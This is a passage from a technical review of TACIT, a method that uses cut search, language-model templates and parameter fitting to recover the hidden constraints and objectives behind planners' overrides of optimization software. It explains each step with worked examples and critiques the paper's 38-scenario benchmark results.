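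Scroccaro and colleagues describe a more cautious response, which is to ignore such records as outliers. They note that an apparently impossible decision may come from faulty data or from a wrong assumption about the constraints. For example, a driver may really visit the same customer twice to deliver a missing package. TACIT always assumes that the constraint is wrong, so one typing error in a recorded plan could remove a limit that everybody obeys.

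The next step is *objective calibration*, which keeps the constraints fixed and estimates new weights. Let x̂ᵢ be the current formulation's recommendation for record i. In terms of scores, TACIT solves:

minimize (ε₁ + ... + ε_N) − λ × (the total of c·xᵢ* − c·x̂ᵢ over all records),

subject to c·z − c·xᵢ* ≤ εᵢ for every feasible alternative z, with εᵢ ≥ 0.

At the solution, εᵢ is the suboptimality loss for record i. Holani and colleagues use the same inequalities, and TACIT likewise generates the alternatives only as needed. TACIT adds the λ term, which rewards weights under which the person's choice beats the current recommendation by a wide margin. This term also discourages the all-zero objective, because weights of zero produce no margin.

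The weights can depend on the case data. In the problem where the formulation counted computing requests but users cared about total demand, which concerns the allocation of graphics processors (GPUs), TACIT's final objective was:

maximize 1.90 × demand served + 0.10 × requests served + 2.42 × processors assigned.

The constraints make the number of processors assigned equal to the demand served, so the objective equals 4.32 × demand + 0.10 × requests. If demand comes in whole units, a plan that serves less demand can score higher only if it serves at least 44 more requests. The objective therefore works almost exactly like the true one, but a reader has to combine two terms to see this.

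TACIT runs this calibration once before it looks for any missing rule, and it stops if the separation loss reaches zero. With only the first motor override, it would stop. If a motor scores 2, any machine value from 2 to 4 makes the user's plan (2, 2) optimal. Unless λ is above 2, calibration sets the machine value to 2, the farthest in that range from 4, where the rejected plan (0, 3) ties with the user's. The rejected plan then scores 6 against the user's 8, so the loss is zero. But (3, 1) and (4, 0) also score 8, so the software could now recommend four motors and no machines. Scroccaro and colleagues' augmented loss discourages such ties by including a margin over every alternative, whereas TACIT's margin applies only to the current recommendation.

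More varied records make this mistake less likely. Once the records include the day with limits of 12 and 8, new weights alone can pass only by using the tolerance Δ.

### Searching for a cut

If the loss is still above zero, TACIT looks for a missing constraint. Its first route, which Bouscary and colleagues call "bottom-up", starts with numbers. An optimization problem searches for the cut a·x ≤ b with the best score, which includes the penalty ρ on each term and the small bonus for a wide margin η:

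maximize (e₁ + ... + e_N)/N − ρ × (number of nonzero weights) + small constant × η,

subject to, for every record i:

- aᵢ·xᵢ* ≤ bᵢ
- aᵢ·x̂ᵢ ≥ bᵢ + η − M(1 − eᵢ)
- eᵢ is 0 or 1.

The margin η must be at least some small positive number, and every weight must be between −1 and 1.

The first constraint prevents the cut from excluding any recorded choice. The second requires the recommendation x̂ᵢ to break the cut by at least η if eᵢ is 1. If eᵢ is 0, the large number M makes the condition easy to satisfy, so the cut doesn't have to exclude that recommendation. The average of the eᵢ is therefore the share of current recommendations that the cut excludes.

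This is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), with one binary variable per record and additional variables to count the nonzero weights. A standard solver can handle it, although TACIT stops each run after 30 seconds.

The coefficients aᵢ and the limit bᵢ can change with the case data. In the motor example, each of the three numbers in a cut could combine a constant, the capacity and the handling limit, so the search would have to set nine weights. The rule x ≥ y and the capacity rule, y ≤ one fifth of the capacity, each need only two of them.

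Larger problems have too many variables for each one to have its own weights, and some variables exist only on certain days. For example, a delivery company might have the same five vehicles every day but different customers. One variable might represent vehicle 3 driving from customer 12 to customer 30. A weight learned for this variable would be useless on a day without those customers. TACIT therefore groups the variables into families by ignoring any index whose range changes from record to record. In this example, it ignores the customers and forms one family for each of the five vehicles, containing all of that vehicle's trips.

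A family's weights can multiply data attached to its variables, such as the distance between two customers. The search can then express "vehicle 3 may drive at most 100 miles" with two nonzero weights, one for distance and one for the limit, whether there are 10 customers or 200. But with shared weights, it can't learn a rule about one particular customer. If every record has the same employees and days, each roster variable is its own family, so a cut can refer to employee 3 on day 7.

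TACIT tries 15 values of the per-term penalty ρ, halving it each time from 128 to 1/128. A cut that excluded every current recommendation would score 1 before the penalty, so no cut with two terms can score above zero until ρ falls below 1/2. Bouscary and colleagues mostly used 128 records per problem, so at ρ = 1/128 the penalty for an additional term equals the gain from excluding one more recommendation. With a penalty this small, a cut can fit chance details of individual records. TACIT keeps cuts from the whole range and uses the separation loss to compare them.

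### Tidying a cut and extending it

The language model receives each cut along with the full formulation and suggests cleaner versions. It can round coefficients, drop negligible terms or add terms that make sense in context. Bouscary and colleagues give the example of rewriting

0.98xᵢ + 1.03xⱼ − 1.01yₖ ≤ 0.97 as xᵢ + xⱼ − yₖ ≤ 1.

Tidying a cut can change which plans it allows. Suppose the three variables are yes-or-no choices and only xᵢ is 1. The left side of the original cut is then 0.98, which is over the limit, so the original cut rejects the plan while the tidied version allows it. TACIT therefore scores the tidied versions as new candidates instead of assuming they are equivalent to the originals.

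Tidying also improved the cut for request 0, which the system could serve only if it served every other request. The original cut puts almost all the weight on request 3, so a plan that serves every request except request 1 violates it by only 0.0001. Coefficients of 0.25 on each of the other requests would express the same rule with a margin of 0.25. The search didn't find this version, possibly because the bonus for a wide margin is small or because the solver ran out of time. The language model's version, z₀ ≤ zᵢ for every other request i, is easier to read and less vulnerable to the solver's rounding errors.

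However, the score does not directly measure readability. If a cut and its tidied version give the same decisions, they have the same separation loss. In the published pseudocode, TACIT scores the original cut first and replaces it only if a later candidate has a strictly lower loss, so taken literally, it would keep the awkward version.

The language model's other task is to extend a cut to similar cases. The cut that kept two employees, numbers 3 and 5, apart only on day 7 was

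0.5x₃,₇ + 0.5x₅,₇ ≤ 0.5,

where x₃,₇ is 1 if employee 3 works on day 7. The language model kept the two employees fixed and let the day vary:

x₃,d + x₅,d ≤ 1 for every day d.

A single cut can't express this rule, because the rule needs a separate inequality for each day. The cut also doesn't show which rule to generalize to. It could instead be extended to forbid any two employees from working together on day 7, or on any day. If employees 3 and 5 work together on any day in a roster that a user chose, TACIT rejects the rule that they can never work together. Otherwise, that rule can have a lower loss than the original cut, because it can also exclude rejected rosters in which they worked together on other days.

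*Generalizing Constraint Models in Constraint Acquisition* (Tsouros, Berden and colleagues, 2024) describes an older method that extends constraints without a language model. It trains a classifier to predict which constraints belong to a problem, using features such as the type of constraint, whether the variables share a row, and how far apart they are. In one example, exams for the same semester must be on different days, and the method can use the constraints for one timetable to produce those for a timetable with more semesters. But it treats every constraint missing from the original list as a negative example. If the list contained only the cut for day 7, the missing cuts for other days would count as evidence that the rule did not apply on those days. TACIT relies on the language model because a few overrides reveal only part of a family.

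### Proposing a template and fitting its numbers

Some repairs need a quantity that the formulation doesn't contain, and no cut on the recorded variables can supply it. Bouscary and colleagues' impossibility theorem proves this for one kind of missing cost. TACIT's second, "top-down" route starts with a template from the language model. The model receives the formulation, the constraints removed at the start, and up to 16 pairs of recommended and chosen plans. It also receives up to five of its earlier templates so that it doesn't repeat them.

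A template can add auxiliary variables, add constraints with unknown numbers, and change the type of an existing variable, for example from fractional to whole. It can't change the objective, so new variables have no effect on the score until objective calibration gives them a weight.

*LLM-SR* (2024), a method for discovering scientific equations, divides the work in the same way. A language model writes the structure of an equation as a short program with placeholders for its constants, and a numerical optimizer fits the constants to data. The optimizer can measure an equation's fit directly by comparing its predictions with observations. TACIT's task is harder because a constraint makes no prediction by itself, so the system has to find numbers that permit the plans people chose and exclude the plans the current formulation recommends.

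Bouscary and colleagues call this step *template completion*. If w stands for the unknown numbers, the problem is:

maximize over w the total, across records, of the smallest violation by x̂ᵢ,

subject to: for every record, some values of the new variables make xᵢ* satisfy the template.

The violation is the total amount by which a plan breaks the template's constraints. A recommended plan doesn't include values for the new variables, so TACIT uses the smallest violation over all their possible values. The template excludes the plan only if no values satisfy the constraints.

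One test problem involves shipping goods in batches of a fixed size. The language model proposed the template

x = L × y,

where x is the amount shipped on a route, y is a whole number of batches and L is the unknown batch size. Suppose users chose shipments of 4 and 6, while the software had recommended 3 and 5:

| Batch size L | Can users ship 4 and 6? | Smallest violation by 3 | Smallest violation by 5 |
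|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | No, 4 is not a multiple of 3 | – | – |
| 4 | No, 6 is not a multiple of 4 | – | – |

The best answer is L = 2, which TACIT recovered in the test. The table compares each recommended shipment with the nearest whole number of batches. If TACIT allowed any number of batches in this comparison, a valid shipment of 4 would appear to break the rule because it isn't equal to zero batches.

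Template completion favors tight rules, much as Kitaoka's method sets each threshold as tightly as the records permit. If users had happened to choose only shipments of 4 and 8, L = 4 would also be allowed, and it would score higher than L = 2 if the software had ever recommended a shipment of 6. The answer is correct only if the records are varied enough to rule out larger batches.

A facility problem from the tests shows this division of work. Facility 4 could serve at most half of any customer's demand, a local rule that the language model had no way to guess. The language model proposed the template x ≤ u × y, where x is the share of a customer's demand that a facility serves, y is 1 if the facility is open, and u is a separate cap for each pair of facility and customer. Template completion then set the caps for facility 4 at 0.5 and all the others at 1, so any other open facility could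 serve a customer's full demand.

This template has many unknown numbers, with 48 caps even for six facilities and eight customers. Completion tightens every cap as far as the chosen plans allow, as long as this excludes more of the recommendations. Completion presumably left the other caps at 1 because each of the other facilities had served each customer in full in at least one record. With only a few records, some of those caps could easily have been too low.

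In a similar transportation problem, at most two origins could ship to any destination. The language model added yes-or-no variables to mark which origins were in use, and TACIT recovered the limit of two. TACIT's formulation also limited each shipment to 24 units, while the true formulation used 1,000, a number too large to matter. The two formulations are equivalent only if no shipment needs to exceed 24 units.

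### Auxiliary variables that matter only through their cost

In another delivery problem, the company wanted to minimize its longest route instead of its total distance. The language model added a variable z and required it to be at least as large as the length of every route. This template has no numbers to fit, and it has no effect at first because z can be large enough for any plan. Once objective calibration moves the weight from total distance to z, the solver has to keep the longest route short. TACIT therefore scores every candidate both before and after calibration.

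In another problem, the hidden goal was to use as few links of a network as possible. TACIT added a yes-or-no variable y for each link, required the flow on a link to be zero unless y was 1, and set the objective to the total of the y variables. The result was equivalent to the true formulation but included an unnecessary constraint that the flow must be at least 0 × y. The language model had probably suggested a minimum flow on each link in use, which was wrong, and template completion made this harmless by setting the minimum to zero.

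The penalty for long routes shows a limit of template completion. The natural template is:

length of route ℓ ≤ D + M × z_ℓ,

where z_ℓ is 1 if the route is long and D is the unknown length at which the penalty begins. Objective calibration then has to find the penalty itself. Bouscary and colleagues use this example to explain how the two steps divide the work, but the completion problem as published can't determine D. If M is large, any route satisfies the constraint when z_ℓ is 1. The smallest violation is therefore zero for every plan and every value of D, so no value of D is better than another.

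In the earlier example, a dispatcher changed routes of 60 and 130 miles to 95 and 100. A penalty on routes longer than D miles can explain this change only if D is at least 100 and less than 130. With D = 90, both the dispatcher's routes would count as long, but only one of the recommended routes would. Objective calibration can't correct a bad value of D because it keeps the constraints fixed. A good value would have to come from the language model or the case data. The separation loss could then compare templates with different values, but nothing in the procedure guides the language model toward the right one.

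### Why cuts accumulate and templates start over

TACIT alternates between cuts and templates for up to five rounds. It stops early if the separation loss reaches zero or the run reaches six hours. It keeps the best formulation so far and replaces it only when a candidate has a strictly lower loss.

Each new search uses the recommendations that remain after the earlier cuts, so it concentrates on errors those cuts did not fix. If the first cut prevents employees 3 and 5 from working together on day 7, a later search might find the same restriction for day 12. The language model receives all the cuts found so far when it looks for a family, and the pattern is clearer from two days than from one.

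The paper is unclear about which cuts enter this collection. The main text describes keeping only the version of each cut with the lowest loss, but the published pseudocode adds every version. Under the pseudocode, a badly tidied cut that forbids a user's choice would stay in the collection, and TACIT would reject every later cut tested together with it.

Templates start again from the original formulation, presumably without the constraints that TACIT removed at the start. Bouscary and colleagues give the reason that errors from earlier changes would otherwise compound. A template is a larger change than a cut, and a wrong auxiliary variable could mislead every later proposal. (The main text describes the language model as working from the current best formulation, but the pseudocode passes it the original one.)

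Starting over from the original formulation makes it harder to combine repairs. Suppose the motor factory has two hidden rules, x ≥ y and a requirement to ship machines in pairs. The cut search finds x ≥ y first, which reduces the loss from 0.8 to 0.3. The language model then proposes the correct template for pairs. Without the cut, this template reduces the loss only to 0.5, which is worse than 0.3, so TACIT discards it. The template would have to include both rules for TACIT to keep it.

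The opposite order works. If TACIT accepts the template first, the next cut search starts from the formulation that contains the template and can add x ≥ y. The outcome can therefore depend on whether TACIT accepts the correct cut or the correct template first.

### Which mistakes by the language model TACIT can catch

The language model can't change the formulation directly. TACIT rejects any proposal that forbids even one recorded choice, whatever its loss. This rule eliminates y ≤ 2 in the motor example, although its loss of 1/3 is much lower than the original formulation's. The rule also prevents a cut from being extended too far, as long as the records include an exception. TACIT fits the numbers in a template by optimization, so the language model doesn't have to guess a batch size or a cap, which is another common source of error.

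The same strictness can eliminate a correct rule. If a user once planned one motor and two machines because a spare motor was in stock, TACIT would reject x ≥ y no matter how many other records supported it. The tolerance Δ doesn't help, because it applies to low scores and not to broken constraints.

When two proposals fit equally well, TACIT keeps whichever it tested first. Both x ≥ y and the capacity rule have a loss of zero on the three motor days. If the numerical search returned the capacity rule, TACIT would accept it and finish the round, and x ≥ y could no longer replace it. The language model's knowledge of motors and machines affects which rules it proposes, but TACIT doesn't use that knowledge to choose between rules with the same loss. TACIT also scores each proposal on the same records it used to fit the numbers, with none held out.

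A proposal can also combine a correct rule with a wrong one. Suppose a template contained x ≥ y and an upper limit on the number of machines. Template completion would set the limit at four, the most the user assembled on any of the three days, because the rejected six-machine plan would then violate the limit by more. The loss would be zero with or without the limit. But on a day with a capacity of 30 and a handling limit of 12, the user would want six motors and six machines, and the repaired software would allow only four machines.

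Li and Hai (2026) study a general version of this problem in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*. They test a formulation by changing its numbers and checking whether the best score moves in the right direction. For example, extra capacity should never make the best plan worse. They prove that such tests can't detect an error in a constraint that doesn't restrict the result in any tested case. However, their tests can create conditions that past records don't include, while TACIT's loss covers only the recorded cases.

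Errors can also occur when TACIT turns a proposal into code. A smaller language model, always DeepSeek-V4-Flash, splits templates into variables, constants and constraints, and translates changes described in words into solver code. On average, it processes more than twice as many tokens (pieces of text) per run as the larger model that proposes the rules. The separation loss tests what the code does, not whether it matches the description.

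Such mismatches are common when language models write whole formulations. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared written formulations with the accompanying solver code for 3,034 problems and six sizes of language model. The two matched in 43.2% of outputs before any repair. ORSMT uses a logic solver to search for a decision that one version permits and the other forbids, and its repairs raised the share of matches to 88.2%. TACIT's error rate is probably lower, because translating a single rule is easier than writing a whole formulation. But TACIT has no comparable check, so a planner who wants to confirm a repair should read the constraints in the final code, not the language model's description of them.

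## How well the combined method recovers hidden rules

A company that runs TACIT can see whether a repair explains its past overrides, but not whether the repair is right. To measure how often it is right, Bouscary and colleagues wrote a true formulation for each test problem, removed or changed part of it, and gave TACIT the damaged version. The simulated user chose the best plans under the true formulation.

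### The test problems

The benchmark contains 38 such pairs of formulations, called *scenarios*, from nine kinds of optimization problem. Seven scenarios are about opening facilities, six about transportation, five about allocating processors, and five about set cover, where the goal is to include every item at the lowest cost. Vehicle routing and staff rosters have four each. Three scenarios involve finding the largest set of points in a network with no two directly linked, two involve network flow, and two involve production planning. Many scenarios combine several errors.

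In the facility scenarios, each case has 6 to 8 possible facilities and 8 to 14 customers, with random demands and costs. In one scenario, a facility can't serve customers more than 50 units away. In another, the facilities can handle only 80% of the capacity stated in the formulation. TACIT isn't given values such as the 50 units and the 80%, so it has to infer them.

Each run used 128 records for training and 256 new cases for testing. The researchers ran every method five times per scenario with newly generated data each time, for 190 runs in total. They sampled the data so that the user overrode the recommendation in at least half the cases.

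The researchers compared TACIT with the original formulation, two versions of the adapted optimization problem (AOP), and a language model working alone. This model received the original formulation as code and pairs of recommended and chosen plans, then wrote a complete new formulation. It had five attempts per run, to match TACIT's five rounds, and the researchers kept the attempt with the lowest separation loss. They tested both TACIT and this baseline with three language models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.6-sol.

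### How the researchers measured success

Bouscary and colleagues report five main measures:

- The *separation rate* is the share of runs whose final formulation has a separation loss of zero, meaning that it explains all the training cases.
- The *feasibility rate* is the share of test cases in which the final formulation recommends a plan that the true formulation permits.
- The *optimality rate* is the share of test cases in which the recommended plan is also within 1% of the best possible score under the true formulation.
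- The *recovery rate* is the share of runs that meet this 1% standard in all 256 test cases.
- The *recoverable rate* is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the five runs achieves recovery.

Recovery is a demanding standard, because a formulation that was right in 99% of cases would pass all 256 only about 8% of the time. Passing them all shows, with 95% confidence, that the formulation fails in fewer than about 1.2% of similar cases. It doesn't prove that the formulation contains the true rule, because a wrong rule, such as the capacity rule in the motor example, can give the same plans in every case tested.

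Calculating the last four measures requires knowing the true formulation. Ren and colleagues point out that in most practical settings, an analyst has to test a learned formulation on recorded decisions that were not in the training data.

### One run or the best of five

| Method and language model | Separation rate | Optimality rate | Recovery rate | Recoverable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formulation | 0% | 17% | – | – |
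| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 18.9% | 37% | 19.5% | 31.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 alone | 29.5% | 47% | 30.0% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol alone | 47.9% | 59% | 46.8% | 60.5% |
| TACIT with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.4% | 61% | 45.3% | 63.2% |
| TACIT with Kimi-K2.6 | 66.8% | 73% | 55.3% | 71.1% |
| TACIT with GPT-5.6-sol | 66.3% | 76% | 64.2% | 78.9% |

The paper's main result is a recoverable rate of 78.9% with GPT-5.6-sol, or 30 of the 38 scenarios, compared with 23 for the language model alone. A scenario counts as a success if at least one of its five runs succeeds. Each run had its own set of records, so one unusually informative set is enough. A company has only one history of overrides and wouldn't know which of five different repairs to trust.

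The combined method recovered the hidden rules in 64.2% of runs, compared with 46.8% for the language model alone. Its 122 successful runs came from 30 scenarios, an average of about four out of five runs in each, so success depended more on the scenario than on luck. Failed runs still gave near-optimal plans in about a third of their test cases on average.

TACIT helped the two weaker models most, raising their recovery rates by about 25 percentage points, compared with 17 for GPT-5.6-sol. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with TACIT did about as well as GPT-5.6-sol alone. TACIT might help models stronger than GPT-5.6-sol even less, although GPT-5.6-sol alone still failed in more than half of its runs.

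The two methods had the same number of attempts, but TACIT used more computing time. Its median run took 2.1 hours on one processor core, compared with 0.2 hours for the language model alone. TACIT used about 154,000 tokens per run from the main language model and 346,000 from the smaller one, while the baseline used 210,000 from the main model. Two hours is not long for a repair that a company might need a few times a year. But a language model that could spend those two hours running the solver, examining the records it failed to explain and revising its work would be a stronger baseline than one that submits five attempts.

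### Why the AOP methods recovered nothing

Neither AOP version recovered the true formulation in any run. Bouscary and colleagues tried three penalties for departing from the predicted plan:

| Penalty | Regression: feasible | Regression: near-optimal | Tree: feasible | Tree: near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original formulation) | 46% | 17% | 46% | 17% |
| 1 | 51% | 13% | 52% | 15% |
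| 16 | 57% | 4% | 57% | 7% |
| 256 | 62% | 1% | 64% | 4% |

A higher penalty makes the software follow the hidden rules more often, but it also makes every plan more like a typical one, which is rarely the best plan for the day. All six settings produced fewer near-optimal plans than the uncorrected software. Choosing the best of the three penalties for each scenario wouldn't have helped, because the recovery rate was zero for all of them.

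These results look much worse than those of Abdellaoui and colleagues, whose log-truck plans followed the hidden rules in every test week. Part of the difference comes from the standard used. With all five rules in force, plans from their best version cost 1.64% more on average than plans from a formulation containing the rules, so it would also have failed a test that required every case to be within 1%. The errors also differ. All of the forestry rules forbid something, whereas some of TACIT's scenarios have a wrong objective or a constraint that excludes good plans. The AOP method keeps the original constraints, so it can't recommend a plan that they wrongly forbid.

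TACIT's baselines also omit the graph neural network that did well in the forestry tests. That network uses the same parameters for every truck movement, so it can handle cases of different sizes. The regression and tree methods use a separate equation or tree for each variable, and Bouscary and colleagues don't explain how they applied them when the number of customers changed from case to case. The comparison is convincing evidence that the two older AOP methods don't recover formulations, but weaker evidence about newer ones.

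### How often a perfect fit is wrong

The researchers also tested parts of TACIT separately, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Every version first removed the constraints that the user's choices violated, and all could adjust the weights in the objective.

| Version | Separation rate | Recovery rate | Recoverable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New objective weights only | 5.8% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Raw cuts | 33.2% | 14.7% | 21.1% |
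| Cuts tidied and extended by the language model | 33.2% | 17.9% | 26.3% |
| Templates with numbers guessed by the language model | 22.6% | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Templates with fitted numbers | 47.9% | 41.1% | 57.9% |
| Full system | 57.4% | 45.3% | 63.2% |

The difference between the first two columns measures overfitting. Raw cuts explained every training case in 63 of the 190 runs but achieved recovery in only 28, so in at least 35 runs the formulation explained all 128 training records but failed on new cases.

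Tidying and extending the cuts did not change the number of perfect fits or the average training loss, but six more runs recovered the hidden rules. This is consistent with background knowledge helping to choose between rules that fit equally well, although six runs is a small difference.

Templates with guessed numbers rarely overfit, with 43 perfect fits and 40 recoveries, but the language model seldom guessed the right numbers. Fitting the numbers by optimization raised recoveries to 78 and perfect fits to 91. Adding cuts to these templates produced 18 more perfect fits but only eight more recoveries.

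A company would see only the fit, so it matters how often a perfect fit recovers the hidden rule. With GPT-5.6-sol, TACIT had 126 perfect fits and 122 recoveries, so at most 97% of the perfect fits recovered the rule. The figure is at most 83% with Kimi-K2.6, 79% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 44% for raw cuts. These are upper limits because a run can recover the rule without fitting every training case, as at least one run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on its own did.

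Repairs made with GPT-5.6-sol were right more often than those made with Kimi-K2.6, even though the two models explained the past overrides in the training records equally often.

### Which errors are hardest to repair

The next table shows the optimality rate by type of error, again with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A scenario with several errors counts in several rows.

| Type of error | Original formulation | Tidied cuts | Fitted templates | Full system |
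|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight in the objective | 24% | 52% | 60% | 61% |
| Missing term in the objective | 22% | 22% | 46% | 43% |
| Missing constraint on particular items | 20% | 43% | 55% | 72% |
| Missing general constraint | 11% | 11% | 49% | 47% |
| Constraint that excludes good plans | 17% | 41% | 77% | 68% |
| Missing variable | 18% | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| Wrong variable type | 1% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

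The combined method helped most with constraints on particular items, such as two specific employees. The language model could not have guessed the cut for such a constraint, but it can extend it.

Cuts did not help with general constraints, and they lowered the results from 77% to 68% for constraints that exclude good plans. Only five scenarios contain this second type of error, so the drop may be due to chance. The search order could also have caused it, since TACIT keeps the first repair it finds when two fit equally well.

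The perfect score for variable types comes from only two scenarios. A language model can often detect this kind of error from the formulation alone, for example when the formulation allows a fractional number of machines.

TACIT's results on missing variables and general constraints depended heavily on the choice of language model. With Kimi-K2.6, TACIT's optimality rate was 74% on missing variables and 69% on general constraints, compared with 46% and 35% for Kimi-K2.6 alone. TACIT relies mainly on the language model to invent a new variable or state a rule for the whole system, so a better model improves these results more than others.

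### Fewer records and imperfect choices

Bouscary and colleagues varied the number of training records and measured the recovery rate:

| Version | 32 records | 64 records | 128 records | 256 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidied cuts | 7.9% | 13.7% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| Fitted templates | 36.8% | 43.2% | 41.1% | 40.5% |
| Full system | 36.3% | 45.8% | 45.3% | 43.2% |

Cuts improved steadily with more data, as expected of a method that overfits. The full system stopped improving at 64 records, and most of its remaining failures probably have a cause other than overfitting, such as the language model never proposing the right structure.

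This suggests that a company with 128 records could train on 64 of them and use the other 64 to check the result, with little or no reduction in the chance of recovering the hidden rules. The check would expose many of the formulations that fit the training records by accident.

The smallest training set contained at least 16 overrides, so the experiment doesn't show how well TACIT works with only three or four. Real records may contain a much smaller share of overrides. At the 5.8% rate seen in Alibaba's warehouses, 128 records would include about seven overrides.

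The researchers also tested user choices that were slightly worse than the best. For each override, they drew a random tolerance between 0 and 5% and replaced the user's plan with the worst permitted plan within that tolerance. If the true formulation permitted the software's recommendation, the new plan still had to beat it by at least 0.5%. TACIT's feasibility rate hardly changed, going from 78% to 79%, but the optimality rate fell from 61% to 53% and the recovery rate from 45.3% to 40.5%. The number of recoverable scenarios fell from 24 to 20.

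This pattern suggests that TACIT still found most of the rules but learned worse weights for the objective. The loss proposed in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, which appeared a month after TACIT, might improve the weights, but nobody has yet tried it with TACIT.

The simulated user was imprecise but never broke a hidden rule, so the test doesn't show how often a single exception would make TACIT reject a correct constraint.

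### Simulated rules and small problems

In each scenario, one fixed formulation governs every choice, with no emergencies, data faults, expired contracts or disagreements between planners. Abdellaoui and colleagues also simulated their overrides, but they used working planners' rules and tested on weeks after the training period. TACIT's test cases come from the same random process as its training cases, so the results don't show how well a repair would work after a factory expanded or demand shifted.

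Many of the published rules are also standard variations from textbooks and research papers, which language models were probably trained on. Examples include minimizing the longest route, shipping in fixed batches and serving only customers within a certain distance. TACIT may therefore do worse on a rule that is peculiar to one company. The results for constraints on particular items partly answer this concern, because a rule that facility 4 can serve only half of a customer's demand wouldn't be in a textbook. But even these rules have a simple, familiar form. A more direct test would replace the variable names with meaningless labels and measure how much recovery falls. Bouscary and colleagues don't report such a test, so it isn't clear how much of the language model's contribution depends on meaningful variable names.

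The problems are also small, with between 54 and 120 variables in a facility case. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Industrial-Scale Optimization Modeling Benchmark*, estimate that industrial problems have from a thousand to a million or more variables and constraints, and warn that toy-sized tests hide the difficulty. TACIT solves the forward problem for every record each time it scores a candidate, so its two-hour running time would grow quickly with problem size. Its 30-second limit on each search for a cut would also become more restrictive.

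The baselines also omit recent methods for learning constraints that the researchers discuss, including Ren and colleagues' method and Kitaoka's 2025 method, which learns constraints and objectives together. The versions of TACIT with only new weights or raw cuts are partial substitutes. Ren and colleagues' method needs a known objective, so it would suit only some of the scenarios. Kitaoka's method and the candidate-rule method of Holani and colleagues need someone to list possible rules in advance, which a language model could now do. Comparing TACIT with either method, using the same language model to write the list, would show how much TACIT's own search adds.

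Other researchers can't yet check most of the benchmark. The paper fully specifies three of the 38 scenarios and describes eight others through examples. It doesn't list results by scenario, so readers can't tell which eight scenarios the system failed in all five runs with GPT-5.6-sol. Bouscary and colleagues promise to release the benchmark, but as of early December 2026 there was no sign of a release, a revised paper or a published reply.

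They also claim that the repairs are easy to inspect, and the published examples support this. For instance, a planner could probably recognize a limit of two origins per destination. But the researchers chose and judged these examples themselves, and they don't report how many constraints a typical repair adds. A review by planners, like the one at Dow, would show whether people can find a wrong rule by reading the repair.
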